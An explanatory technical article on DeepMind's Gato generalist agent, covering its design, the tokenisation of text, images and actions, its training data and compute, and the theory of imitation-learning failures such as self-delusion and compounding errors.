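# Gato and the case for one model that plays games, describes images, chats and controls robots

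## What Gato was and what it set out to test

Gato is an AI system that DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented on 12 May 2022. It is a single neural network with about 1.2 billion adjustable numbers. It used the same values of those numbers to play Atari video games, write captions for images, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The final version of the Gato paper, *A Generalist Agent*, appeared that November in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

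Specialised systems already did most of these jobs better, but Gato was new in doing them all with a single network. It produced sentences in response to a question, button presses in response to a game screen and motor commands in response to a view from the robot's camera.

### The ideas behind it

A neural network is a large collection of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, also called a parameter, which is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The network's architecture is how many units it has and how they are connected. In *One Big Net For Everything* (2018), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber calls a network's weights its program. In this sense, two networks with the same architecture but different weights are different programs.

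Gato is a transformer, the design also used in language models such as GPT-3. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are pieces of text. In Gato, a token can also be a patch of an image or a single number, such as the angle of a robot's joint. At each position, the transformer combines information from earlier positions, giving more influence to the relevant ones, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training, known as next-token prediction, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next in a real sequence slightly more probable. To generate output, a program draws a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

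A function that takes what an agent has observed and returns its next action is a policy. There are two main ways to train one. In reinforcement learning the policy acts, the environment returns rewards (points in a game, say), and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward in total. In behaviour cloning there is no trial and error. Someone records an expert at work, and training makes the policy predict the expert's actions. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation and $a_t$ the recorded action, the two methods look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises, respectively,

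$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t).$$

DeepMind used behaviour cloning to train Gato to copy recorded behaviour. The training objective contains no reward, so how good the policy can be depends on the recordings. Most of the specialist agents whose behaviour Gato copied had earlier been trained with reinforcement learning.

An agent's embodiment is the body it controls, with its own sensors and actions. A screen with a joystick is one embodiment, and a robot arm with cameras is another. Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, distinguish embodied tasks from passive ones such as labelling an image. Each input in a passive task stands alone, whereas every action in an embodied task changes what the agent observes next. Gato had to do both kinds of task. The retrospective also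 suggests what researchers then took for granted, namely that each new kind of data "has required new architectures" and that acting in an environment over time requires reinforcement learning. Gato used one architecture for all its data and was trained without reinforcement learning.

New kinds of data had required new architectures because designers build assumptions about a problem, called inductive biases, into the network so that it does not have to learn them. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used a convolutional network in their Atari-playing system, the deep Q-network (DQN). A convolutional network slides the same small filters across every part of a picture, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere after learning it in one corner, and it does not have to learn from data that neighbouring pixels belong together. This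 works well for pictures but helps little with a list of joint angles.

The last term is fine-tuning: further training of an already trained network on a small dataset for a new task. Fine-tuning changes the weights.

### Same architecture, or same weights

"One system for many tasks" can mean one learning method that is retrained for each task, or one trained network that performs them all. People often confuse the two, and DQN is the standard example. Mnih and colleagues used the same learning algorithm, architecture and settings on 49 Atari games, and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. But they trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played Pong was no use at Breakout. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a popular account of the work, described DQN as working "straight 'out of the box' across all these games", which is true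 of the method but easy to misread as a description of one trained network.

Results like DQN's are evidence that a learning method is general, while the Gato paper claims that the trained network itself is general. For one set of weights to handle many tasks, training on one task must not overwrite what the network learned from another, and the input alone must be enough to produce the right behaviour.

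DeepMind had already tried this within a single domain. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network by reinforcement learning on 57 Atari games at once, with 200 million frames of play per game. With random play scored as 0% and a human player as 100%, the shared network averaged 176.9%, while separate networks for each game averaged 957.6%. A few very high scores can raise such averages, and the shared network's median was only 59.7%. On 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D world, the shared network did better than separate ones, scoring 49.4% against 44.5%, with the score on each task capped at 100%. Some of that lead came from an automatic tuning procedure that the separate networks did not get, and without it the shared network scored 46.5%. Sharing weights could therefore lower scores substantially or raise them slightly, even among tasks with the same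 kind of screen and controls.

Gato extended the idea to domains whose inputs and outputs take different forms. IMPALA's network received no task label because the picture on the screen was enough to identify the task, but Gato often needed more help. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), a run can begin with a prompt such as a recorded demonstration of the task, after which the network alternates between receiving observations and producing actions.

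The distinction also affects how to read Gato's results. When DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on a new task, it produced a new set of weights for that task. Such a result can be good evidence that Gato adapts easily, but it does not show that one fixed network can do the new task along with all the others.

### Forerunners

Before Gato, *One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) described a single network, MultiModel, trained on eight datasets at once. They covered speech recognition, image classification, captioning, English grammar and translation in four directions, but no tasks that involved acting. Small separate networks converted each kind of data into a common format, and a command token such as "To-English" indicated the task. MultiModel fell short of the best specialised systems. On image classification, the right label was among its top five guesses 86% of the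 time, against 95% for the best system. But tasks with little data did better when trained alongside others. Trained on grammar alone, the network got 11.7% of its sentence diagrams entirely right, which rose to 12.7% with image classification added and 14.5% with all eight tasks. The shared data may not explain the whole gain, because the eight-task network could also draw on 240 specialised sub-networks, while single-task networks had 60.

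Schmidhuber's 2018 proposal did include action, and it closely resembles what DeepMind later did. A copy of the big network, or some other learning system, first learns a new skill by slow trial and error, and the inputs and outputs of the successful runs are stored. The big network then trains on those recordings together with recordings of all the older skills worth keeping. This adds the new skill without erasing the old ones and requires no further interaction with the environment. Schmidhuber expected that fitting many skills into one network would force related skills to share parts of it, and that the network would then learn new skills faster. This expectation is also the most interesting part of the case for Gato, and the hardest to confirm.

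In June 2021, two papers used transformers for control, which they treated as sequence prediction. *Decision Transformer*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), trained a transformer on sequences of three repeating items: the total reward still to come, the state of the environment and the action taken. To use the trained network, one enters a high value for the reward to come, and the network outputs actions that would plausibly go with it. This let the method learn from mixed or mediocre recordings. On Breakout it scored 267.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, while the same network without the reward value (plain behaviour cloning) scored 138.9. Results varied widely between training runs, and on another game, Qbert, the two scored about the same. A textbook of August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still gives the idea a whole chapter. It names the central limitation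 as difficulty with stitching, which means joining good stretches from different recordings into a run better than any of them.

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, went further in removing special structure. Their Trajectory Transformer converted every number in the state and the action into discrete tokens and treated them as "simply a stream of data". A single predictor replaced several components that reinforcement learning usually keeps separate, such as a policy, a model of the environment and an estimator of future reward. They chose actions using beam search, a procedure borrowed from language processing that extends several candidate sequences at a time and keeps the best.

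Like DQN, both 2021 systems used a separately trained network for each environment. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022), from the same year as Gato, used a single set of weights for many games. Gato kept the stream of tokens but dropped the reward figure, which puts it closer to the plain behaviour cloning that Chen and colleagues had used as a comparison. Dropping the reward is defensible when the recordings come from good players, and Gato's mostly did. None of the earlier systems had used one set of weights for text, games and a physical robot.

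### The hypothesis and the reasons for it

*A Generalist Agent* tests the hypothesis that a single agent can be trained to be generally capable on a large number of tasks, and that it can learn to succeed at still more with little extra data. The paper concedes that no agent could excel at every task, least of all those far from its training data.

The claims of breadth and easy adaptation need different evidence. A big enough network could satisfy the claim of breadth by storing hundreds of skills that have nothing in common. That might still be convenient, since one network is easier to maintain than hundreds. But for a network to adapt easily to a new task, something it learned on the old tasks has to carry over. Most of the practical appeal of a generalist depends on this, particularly in robotics, where every demonstration takes someone's time and wears down the machine.

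Why use a single sequence model for the purpose? The paper gives three reasons.

One benefit of using a single model across tasks is that engineers no longer have to design a policy network with suitable inductive biases for each domain. Somebody must still decide how to write images and joint movements as a sequence, but only once for each kind of data.

Another argument for a single model is that it can use more data. It can train on anything that fits into a flat sequence, so recordings from a robot arm, a chat log and a captioned photograph can all go into the same training run. This certainly increases the quantity of data, but experiments are needed to find out whether captioned photographs make a robot any better at stacking blocks. The Atari results from IMPALA were a warning that added tasks can also interfere with each other.

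The remaining reason is scale. Sequence models had kept improving as researchers added data, computation and parameters. The paper also cites what Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the "bitter lesson", that general methods that make good use of computation tend eventually to overtake specialised ones. In 2022 the evidence for steady gains from scale came largely from language, where a model can be slow and still be useful, whereas a robot arm needs its next command on time. DeepMind therefore gave Gato 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, because that was about the largest size that could control a real robot in real time. This requirement limited how far DeepMind could scale the model, though it expected the limit to rise as hardware and architectures improved.

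DeepMind's broadest test ran the one trained network on 604 control tasks and compared its scores with those of the specialists that had supplied the data. This gives direct evidence about breadth, but it doesn't show whether the tasks helped one another, because that depends on how the same network would have done with less varied training. To study adaptation, DeepMind ran controlled comparisons, training networks on different mixtures of data and then fine-tuning each on tasks held out of the original training. If a network trained on everything needs fewer demonstrations than one trained from scratch, the earlier training helped, and the results from narrower mixtures give some idea of which data was responsible.

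DeepMind also trained the model at three sizes on the same data, which can show a trend but hardly establish a law. The tests on the real robot arm tested everything at once, including the network's response time, since 20 actions per second leaves 0.05 seconds for each. It is harder to tell from DeepMind's experiments how much Gato loses by leaving out hand-designed structure, because measuring that requires a comparison with a system that has the structure and, ideally, the same training data. Most of the useful comparisons come from other systems, many of them built after Gato.

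## How Gato turns images, text and robot movements into one token sequence

Gato uses one set of weights to chat, play Atari and move a robot arm, so data from all these domains has to reach the network in one format. That format is a sequence of up to 1,024 tokens, the length of Gato's context window. DeepMind's engineers wrote the rules for converting data into this format and converting the output back into actions, and several of Gato's limits come from those rules rather than from anything the network learned. *A Generalist Agent* gives one rule each for text, images, discrete values such as button presses, and continuous values such as joint angles.

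### Text, images and button presses

Gato splits text into subwords with a program called SentencePiece, which keeps common words whole and breaks rarer ones into fragments. The vocabulary has 32,000 subwords, numbered from 0 to 31,999, so a sentence becomes a short list of integers. A lookup table then converts each integer into a vector of 2,048 learned numbers for the network.

For an image, the tokeniser cuts the picture into patches of 16×16 pixels and lists them row by row from the top left. A 128×128 camera image yields 8×8 = 64 patches. The tokeniser rescales the pixel values to between −1 and 1 and divides them by 4. It never assigns the patches integers, so they are tokens only in a loose sense. Instead, a small convolutional block, trained with the rest of the network, turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of the same length as a text token's. Gato can therefore take images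 as input but cannot output them. The block is an inductive bias of the same kind as the convolutional layers in DQN, though a much smaller one, so Gato still has some hand-designed structure.

Gato also adds two learned vectors to each patch to mark its position in the image, one for its row and one for its column. In the paper's example, an image 80 pixels wide and 64 high has 20 patches. One patch runs from 25% to 50% of the way down and from 40% to 60% of the way across, which on a scale of 128 steps is rows 32 to 64 and columns 51 to 77. During training, Gato picks a row and a column at random from these ranges. After training, it uses the midpoints, row 48 and column 64. Because the positions are relative to the image's size, small and large images share the same two tables of vectors.

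*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), DeepMind's later robot agent, kept Gato's treatment of numbers but replaced its image encoding. It used a separate image encoder, trained in advance and then frozen, which assigns each piece of an image the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. This made training faster, since each image needed encoding only once, and allowed the network to predict image tokens.

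Button presses are already integers, so Gato uses them nearly as they are, in a range from 0 to 1,023. That range overlaps with the text vocabulary, as *On Realization of Intelligent Decision-Making in the Real World* (2022) states in describing a later model with a similar scheme. Button 5 and subword 5 are the same integer and start from the same learned vector. The network has to distinguish them by context, with some help from a position code that all action tokens share and observations lack.

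### Joint angles and other continuous values

Continuous values are harder to fit into a vocabulary. A joint angle might lie between −3 and 3, while another sensor's readings run into the hundreds. If 1,024 equal bins had to cover everything from −256 to 256, each would be 0.5 wide, far too coarse for a joint. So Gato first compresses the readings with a version of mu-law, a formula from digital telephony that keeps fine distinctions among small values and gives them up among large ones:

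$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(|x|\mu + 1)}{\log(M\mu + 1)}, \qquad \mu = 100,\; M = 256.$$

Take a sensor reading of 1.0. The numerator is log 101 and the denominator log 25,601, so

$$F(1.0) = \frac{4.615}{10.150} \approx 0.455.$$

The tokeniser clips the result to the range from −1 to 1, which leaves 0.455 unchanged, and divides that range into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0. The value lies $(0.455 + 1)/2 \approx 72.7\%$ of the way along the range, in bin 744. The tokeniser then adds 32,000 so that the number doesn't overlap with those used for text tokens, and the reading becomes token 32,744.

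Every reading between about 0.984 and 1.004 gets this token. The bins are about 0.0002 wide near zero, 0.02 near 1 and 2 near 100, so for larger readings the error stays at around 2% of the value or less. Readings above 256 go in the highest bin, and readings below -256 go in the lowest.

Gato does not compress action values, because they already lay between −1 and 1 in all of DeepMind's environments. The same number can therefore have two tokens. For example, 0.5 becomes 32,710 as a sensor reading and 32,768 as a motor command.

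DeepMind had already used the formula in *WaveNet*, a network that generates speech. There, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) set μ = 255 and reduced the 65,536 possible values of an audio sample to 256. Their version assumes inputs between −1 and 1, and Gato's extra constant M extends it to inputs of up to 256. They also explained why one might treat a continuous quantity as a set of categories. A network that outputs a probability for every bin makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For control, this means that if half the recorded experts steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the network can put half its probability on each direction. A network that outputs a single best number might output the average and hit the obstacle.

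The drawback is that the network has to learn the order of the numbers from data, including the fact that bin 744 lies next to bin 745. Training penalizes a prediction that is one bin off as much as one that is 500 bins off.

This way of writing actions is usually called binning. *OAT* (2026) still calls it the most commonly used approach and notes that every possible sequence of tokens decodes to a valid action. However, binning produces long sequences. Many newer robot models predict an action chunk, a block of several future actions, all at once, and *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) counts 56 tokens for a chunk of only eight steps with seven numbers each. Binning also works poorly for robots that act many times a second. *FAST* (2025) found that models trained on binned actions predict worse and worse as the sampling rate rises, because consecutive tokens become so alike that a network can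 do well in training by more or less repeating the last action. *FAST* instead describes the whole chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves, much as image compression does. Other researchers train a network to compress the chunk into a few symbols, and *BiCAT* (2026) lists more than half a dozen such schemes.

Observations took up nearly all of Gato's tokens. The length of its actions was a smaller problem because Gato predicted one action at a time.

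### The layout of a timestep

Once everything is a token, the order has to be fixed. At each timestep the observations come first, sorted alphabetically by the name of the data field. A separator token follows, and then the action. With $k$ text tokens, $m$ image patches, $n$ other observed values and $A$ numbers in the action, one timestep looks like this:

$$[\,y_1,\ldots,y_k,\; x_1,\ldots,x_m,\; z_1,\ldots,z_n,\; |,\; a_1,\ldots,a_A\,]$$

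An episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, is a sequence of timesteps, and $T$ timesteps take up $T(k + m + n + 1 + A)$ tokens. Each observation token also has a code for its place within the timestep, which helps the network recognise, for example, the third joint angle in each timestep. Captions and web pages contain no actions, so they need no separator.

The block-stacking robot's data fills the window quickly. At each timestep, its two cameras each supply a 128×128 image, and together the images take up 128 tokens. The action adds five tokens (four for moving the arm and one for the gripper) and the separator adds one, for a total of 134 before counting the joint angles. Dividing the paper's token total for the stacking data by the number of episodes and the 400 timesteps in each implies about 157 tokens per timestep. The window therefore holds about six and a half timesteps,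 or a third of a second of experience at 20 actions per second.

RoboCat kept the 1,024-token context but added an image of the desired result to every timestep, so even less history fit. Bousmalis and colleagues put it at roughly three timesteps.

Atari is simpler, with one screen and one button press per step. *Gato's generalisation*, a sceptical essay on the Alignment Forum, estimates that perhaps 50 frames fit in Gato's context window, assuming 20 patches per screen as in the Gato paper's worked example. That may be too high. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) report that their own model's window covers 19 times as many Atari timesteps as Gato's. Their model attends to 512 tokens, so Gato would have to hold far fewer than 50 frames. The number depends on the screen size one assumes Gato received.

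They got their longer window by squeezing the whole observation into one vector and the action into another, so a timestep always takes two places in the sequence, whether it holds a camera image or a list of joint angles. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, this fit more than 25 times as many timesteps into the window. But the scheme has to pad observation vectors to a fixed length of 377 and use different output layers and error measures for images, continuous values and discrete ones. Gato's layout of one token per number wastes space, but it lets the model use a single output layer for everything it produces.

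### What the network learns to predict

In a language model every token is both an input and a target. In Gato only text and actions are targets. The training loss for a batch of sequences is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\big(s^{(b)}_l \mid s^{(b)}_1,\ldots,s^{(b)}_{l-1}\big),$$

where $s^{(b)}_l$ is token $l$ of sequence $b$, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and the mask $m(b,l)$ equals 1 if the token is text or part of an agent's action and 0 otherwise. Image patches, joint readings and other non-text observations still influence every later prediction, but the network pays no penalty for failing to foresee them. On control data this is behaviour cloning, with each action split into its separate numbers. DeepMind left the prediction of observations to future work, and both Bousmalis and colleagues and Gallouédec and colleagues later found that adding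 it helped.

Because of the mask, a plain-text sequence contributes about 30 times as many terms to the loss as a sequence from the stacking robot. Essentially all 1,024 tokens in the text sequence are targets, compared with about 33 in the robot sequence (five in every 157). DeepMind set the mixture of training data by sequence, not by target, so text influenced training more than its share of the mixture suggests.

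### Prompts in place of task labels

The network can often identify the domain from the layout of its input alone, since Atari screens look nothing like a list of joint angles. But tasks within one domain can share the same body, sensors and controls. For example, the first frame of a simulated kitchen doesn't show whether the task is to open the drawer or close it.

DeepMind used prompts, as in language models, to identify the task instead of giving each task a number. In 25% of the training sequences, it put part of another episode at the start, recorded from the same specialist on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, where the finished task is often visible, so they show the goal. The other half came from random points in the episode. The remaining 75% of sequences had no prompt, so the network had to infer the task from the observations and actions in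 the sequence itself.

When testing Gato on control tasks, DeepMind by default gave it the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. This fills the context window but covers only about the first third of a second of a task with two camera images. Such a prompt can indicate which body Gato is controlling and the style of movement, but is unlikely to show the blocks stacked.

DeepMind fine-tuned Gato for new tasks instead of teaching it through prompts. Ideally, Gato would perform an unfamiliar task after one demonstration in its prompt, with no change to its weights, but the paper explains that tokenised demonstrations were too long for an informative one to fit in accelerator memory.

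*Gato's generalisation* argues that prompting with a goal works only when the goal looks very much like those in the training data. It suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the network learns to recognise each domain from the "signature" of its token layout and then handles the domains mostly separately. Gato would then be a set of specialists, with the token layout determining which one is used. The essay proposes testing this by measuring how early in the network a simple classifier can identify the current task. Early identification would not settle the matter, because any competent generalist also has to distinguish between tasks.

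### The acting loop

To put the trained network to work, a control program runs the following cycle, which *A Generalist Agent*, DeepMind's announcement, also describes:

1. The program tokenises the prompt, if there is one, and places it at the start of the sequence.
2. The environment supplies an observation. The program tokenises it and appends it, followed by the separator.
3. The program draws tokens from the network one at a time, appending each to the sequence, until it has as many as the action needs.
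4. The program reverses the tokenisation. For a motor command, it subtracts 32,000 and converts the bin number back into a value between −1 and 1.
5. The environment carries out the action and returns the next observation, and the cycle resumes at step 2.

Drawing the numbers of an action one by one is known as autoregressive sampling. Each number depends on those already drawn, so the parts of a movement can fit together. If one number moves the arm left, for example, the network can choose the remaining numbers to match. But the network has to run once per number, which means five runs for every movement of the stacking arm. This was too slow for the real robot, so DeepMind cut the history to a single timestep and produced all five numbers in one run.

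As new tokens arrive, the oldest ones drop out of the window, starting with the prompt. To reduce this loss, DeepMind added a memory technique from a model named Transformer-XL when running Gato, though not during training. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) explains that the technique stores the network's internal results for the previous segment and lets the current segment draw on them. Each layer looks one segment further back than the layer below, so the theoretical reach is the number of layers times the length of the stored segment. With Gato's 24 layers and a stored segment of, for example, 1,024 tokens, that would be 24,576 tokens. DeepMind reports that the memory was beneficial, but Gato may not use much of that reach because it was not trained with the memory.

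### Where the recordings came from

Gato was trained on 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images, which together make up the 604 tasks usually quoted for it. Each training sequence had an 85.3% chance of coming from the control data and a 14.7% chance of coming from the text and image data.

| Domain | Tasks | Sampling weight | Source of the episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games, two sets | 79 | 19.5% | one reinforcement learning agent per game |
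| DM Control Suite, simulated bodies, four versions | 110 | 17.8% | reinforcement learning agents |
| DM Lab, first-person 3D world | 254 | 9.4% | one IMPALA agent trained on 18 levels |
| BabyAI, instructions in a grid world | 46 | 9.1% | scripted bot with access to hidden information |
| Meta-World, simulated robot arm | 45 | 9.0% | reinforcement learning agents |
| Modular RL, walkers with missing limbs | 38 | 8.2% | reinforcement learning agents, a separate one per body |
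| Procgen, games with generated levels | 16 | 5.3% | one reinforcement learning agent per game |
| Block stacking, simulated and real | 2 | 2.7% | an earlier DeepMind stacking agent |
| DM Manipulation Playground, simulated arm | 4 | 1.7% | agent trained on human demonstrations |
| Sokoban, box-pushing puzzle | 1 | 1.3% | reinforcement learning agent |
| Playroom, simulated room | 1 | 1.3% | not stated |
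| MassiveText: web pages, books, news, code | – | 6.7% | people, mostly |
| M3W: web pages with their images | – | 4.0% | people, mostly |
| Six captioning and question-answering sets | – | 4.0% | people, mostly |

Counting 596 tasks somewhat overstates their variety. The 254 DM Lab tasks all use the same 3D engine and controls. The 110 Control Suite tasks are about 30 tasks in four versions: one with the body's state as input, one with camera images, and two in which DeepMind randomly altered properties such as joint stiffness and limb size, by 5–10% in one and 20–40% in the other. The Modular RL bodies, however, do differ in their inputs and outputs, since each lacks a different set of limbs.

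Much of the recording took place while the specialists were still learning, so it included a good deal of poor play. DeepMind kept only episodes whose total reward reached at least 80% of what it called the expert return. A single lucky episode would make a bad yardstick, so the expert return is the best average over any run of $W$ consecutive episodes:

$$\max_{j}\; \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=j}^{j+W-1} R_i ,$$

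where $R_i$ is the total reward of episode $i$, and $W$ is 1,000 or a tenth of all the episodes, whichever is smaller. The selection seems to have been severe. DeepMind recorded about 20,000 episodes for each Atari game, but the 51 standard games have only 63,400 in the final dataset, or some 1,240 per game. The filter also brings reward back in by the side door, since reward decided which behaviour Gato got to copy.

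For the image datasets, DeepMind built each training sequence by joining five image-text pairs and padding or cropping the result to 1,024 tokens. It took random stretches of that length from long episodes and documents.

### The training run

The transformer has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, the units that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. DeepMind trained it for 1 million steps. Every step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so over the whole run the network processed

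$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 512 \times 1{,}024 \approx 524 \text{ billion}$$

token positions, only some of which were targets. As a guard against overfitting, training skipped each half-layer at random 10% of the time.

The control data came to about 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly three times what the training run could use, and the run sampled it unevenly. The standard Atari games have 1.26 billion tokens and a sampling weight of 9.5%, so the network went over them about 40 times. It went over the data from the real stacking robot about seven times. The more strongly altered version of the Control Suite has 791 billion tokens and a weight of 3%, so the network saw only 2% of it. DeepMind aimed for a roughly even mixture of domains, then raised the weight of some larger and better datasets by hand. The paper doesn't report how different weights would change the results.

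Training took about four days on a 16×16 slice of TPU v3, Google's own AI chip. The paper doesn't specify whether the 256 units are whole chips or the cores inside them. Slides by Google show a full installation of 1,024 chips as a 32×32 grid, so a 16×16 slice should be 256 chips. According to Google Cloud's *TPU v3* page, each chip has two cores and a peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second, so 256 chips could perform at most about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations in four days. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or $3.7 \times 10^{21}$ for Gato. That is about a third of the peak, a believable rate for a large training run. If the units were cores, there would be only 128 chips, and they would have had to run at about two thirds of their peak, which is much less likely.

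Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power behind AI, also counted 256 chips and estimated about 24,600 chip-hours, or $49,000 at the rental price of the time. PaLM, a language model that Google trained in the same period, used about 340 times as many chip-hours, on newer chips. Gato was therefore cheap to train by 2022 standards. The estimate covers only the final training run and leaves out the specialist models that produced most of the behavior Gato learned to copy. DeepMind trained 79 of these specialists for Atari alone, each on 200 million steps of play.

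## Theory: what can go wrong when a sequence model copies experts

During training, every action in Gato's context window came from an expert. When Gato runs, the actions in the window are its own, apart from any in the prompt. The training loss does not account for this change, and two well-studied failures result. The network can misidentify the task it is doing, and small errors can lead it into situations the recordings never covered. Even a perfect copy would reproduce the expert's shortcomings along with the skill.

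### When the model's own actions count as evidence

Some months before Gato appeared, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) described a failure called self-delusion, in which a sequence model treats an action it picked at random as evidence about its task. Four of these researchers also worked on Gato.

Suppose two tasks look identical at the start. In task L the expert always goes left, in task R always right, and the two are equally common in the training data. Someone watching a recording sees the expert go left. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence,

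$$P(L \mid \text{left}) = \frac{P(\text{left} \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(\text{left} \mid L)\,P(L) + P(\text{left} \mid R)\,P(R)} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The inference is sound, because the expert knew the task. It also helps to predict the expert's later actions, so training strengthens it.

Now let the network act, with nothing to indicate the task. It gives each direction a probability of ½, and the control program happens to draw "left". This draw carries no information about the task. The notation do(left) marks an action that someone sets from outside instead of observing it, and the correct probability is

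$$P(L \mid do(\text{left})) = P(L) = \tfrac12.$$

But a "left" token looks the same whoever produced it. The network therefore computes the first probability, not the second, and continues with task L. Half the time the task is really R, so the network solves the wrong task in half of its episodes.

Any agent without a hint would get the first move wrong half the time. A sensible one would treat the move as a guess and change course when the results were bad, and this is where a deluded model fails. Ortega and colleagues show it with five levers, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Say the model pulls lever 3 at random and wins nothing. The probability that lever 3 is the best, which started at 20%, ought to fall:

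$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 8\%.$$

If the model also counts its own pull as an expert's choice, the probability rises instead:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 33\%.$$

In two of three published sample runs, a model that treated its own choices as evidence about which lever was best settled on a wrong one. In one of those runs, it pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. A model that did not treat its own choices as evidence found the best lever in all three of its runs.

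More feedback does not always help a cloned policy. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar five-lever problem for 2,000 steps. On some settings the cloned policy repeated its first choice, so it was right in only a fifth of episodes. Small changes in the expert's error rate or the noise in the feedback could start or stop this behaviour. It was less likely when the expert made more errors, because the expert's actions then revealed less about the task. On several simulated control tasks, cloned policies did worse with access to their own history than without it, which is a concern for a design that puts the history in the context window.

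These problems don't matter if the observation identifies the task. The theory therefore predicts little trouble on Atari, where each game looks different, and more on tasks that share a body and sensors. Gallouédec and colleagues' Jack of All Trades may have confused some of its tasks for this reason.

DeepMind's defence was the demonstration prompt. An expert really did choose the actions in a prompt $d$, so the network is right to learn from them:

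$$P(L \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid L)}{P(d \mid L) + P(d \mid R)}.$$

If the excerpt is nine times as likely under the true task as under the other, the model pursues the wrong task in 10% of episodes instead of 50%. If the excerpt shows only an opening common to both tasks, the rate stays at 50%. The second case is a real concern for the stacking robot, whose prompt is very short. *A Generalist Agent* reports that early experiments with differently structured prompts gave very similar performance, and attributes this to the short context window. Once the prompt has dropped out of the window, self-delusion can even help, because a model that began on the right task keeps treating its own actions as evidence for that task.

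Counterfactual teaching is a more thorough remedy, which DeepMind did not try on Gato. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples its own action and carries it out. An expert who knows the task then reveals the right action, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action. The model's history now contains its own actions, which have no link to the hidden task, so it learns not to treat them as evidence of what the task is.

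Recordings cannot replace a live expert, because once the model goes left where the recorded expert went right, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with "left" may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues stress that more data does not solve this, and leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Most of Gato's experts were programs running in simulation, so DeepMind could in principle have queried them during training, though this would have taken considerable resources.

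*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) proposes a method that needs access to the environment but no answers from the expert. The imitator explores with its own policy, and a second model learns to infer the hidden variable from what happens. The second model then labels the expert's recordings for training and guides the imitator when it acts.

A related difficulty arises when the expert sees more than the imitator, as the scripted BabyAI bot in Gato's data did. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compared copying such an expert with ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated walking tasks, and found that the better method depended on how random the hidden dynamics were. An expert trained with noise added to its movements could also produce a better imitator than one trained for the target environment.

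### How small errors grow

A clone that has identified its task can still drift off course. Suppose that at each step it departs from the expert's action with probability ε, measured on situations from the expert's own episodes. An episode lasts T steps, and each bad step costs at most 1. In the worst case the clone never recovers from its first mistake, because it lands in a situation it has no data for. A mistake at step 1 then costs T steps, a mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most

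$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \cdots + 1\big) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

If ε is only an average and the mistakes cluster at the start, the loss can approach $T^2\varepsilon$. This is the quadratic bound of Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as

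$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, π the clone and π* the expert. They add that some problems really do show this quadratic growth.

A block-stacking episode has 400 steps. If the clone made one mistake per thousand steps and no mistake affected later steps, it would average 0.4 mistakes per episode. If it could never recover from a mistake, it could lose up to about 80 steps per episode by the simple sum above, and four times as many in an episode twice as long.

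The bound is lower when the expert can recover from the clone's mistakes. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the clone also keeps its error rate at $\varepsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the expert can recover within five steps, the bound falls from 80 lost steps per stacking episode to two.

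Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to lower the clone's error rate in those unfamiliar situations. The clone acts, the expert labels the situations it reached with the correct actions, and the clone trains again on all the data so far. Counterfactual teaching also requires these labels from the expert, but uses them to address self-delusion. A clone that predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from DAgger, whereas self-delusion persists however well the clone fits its recordings.

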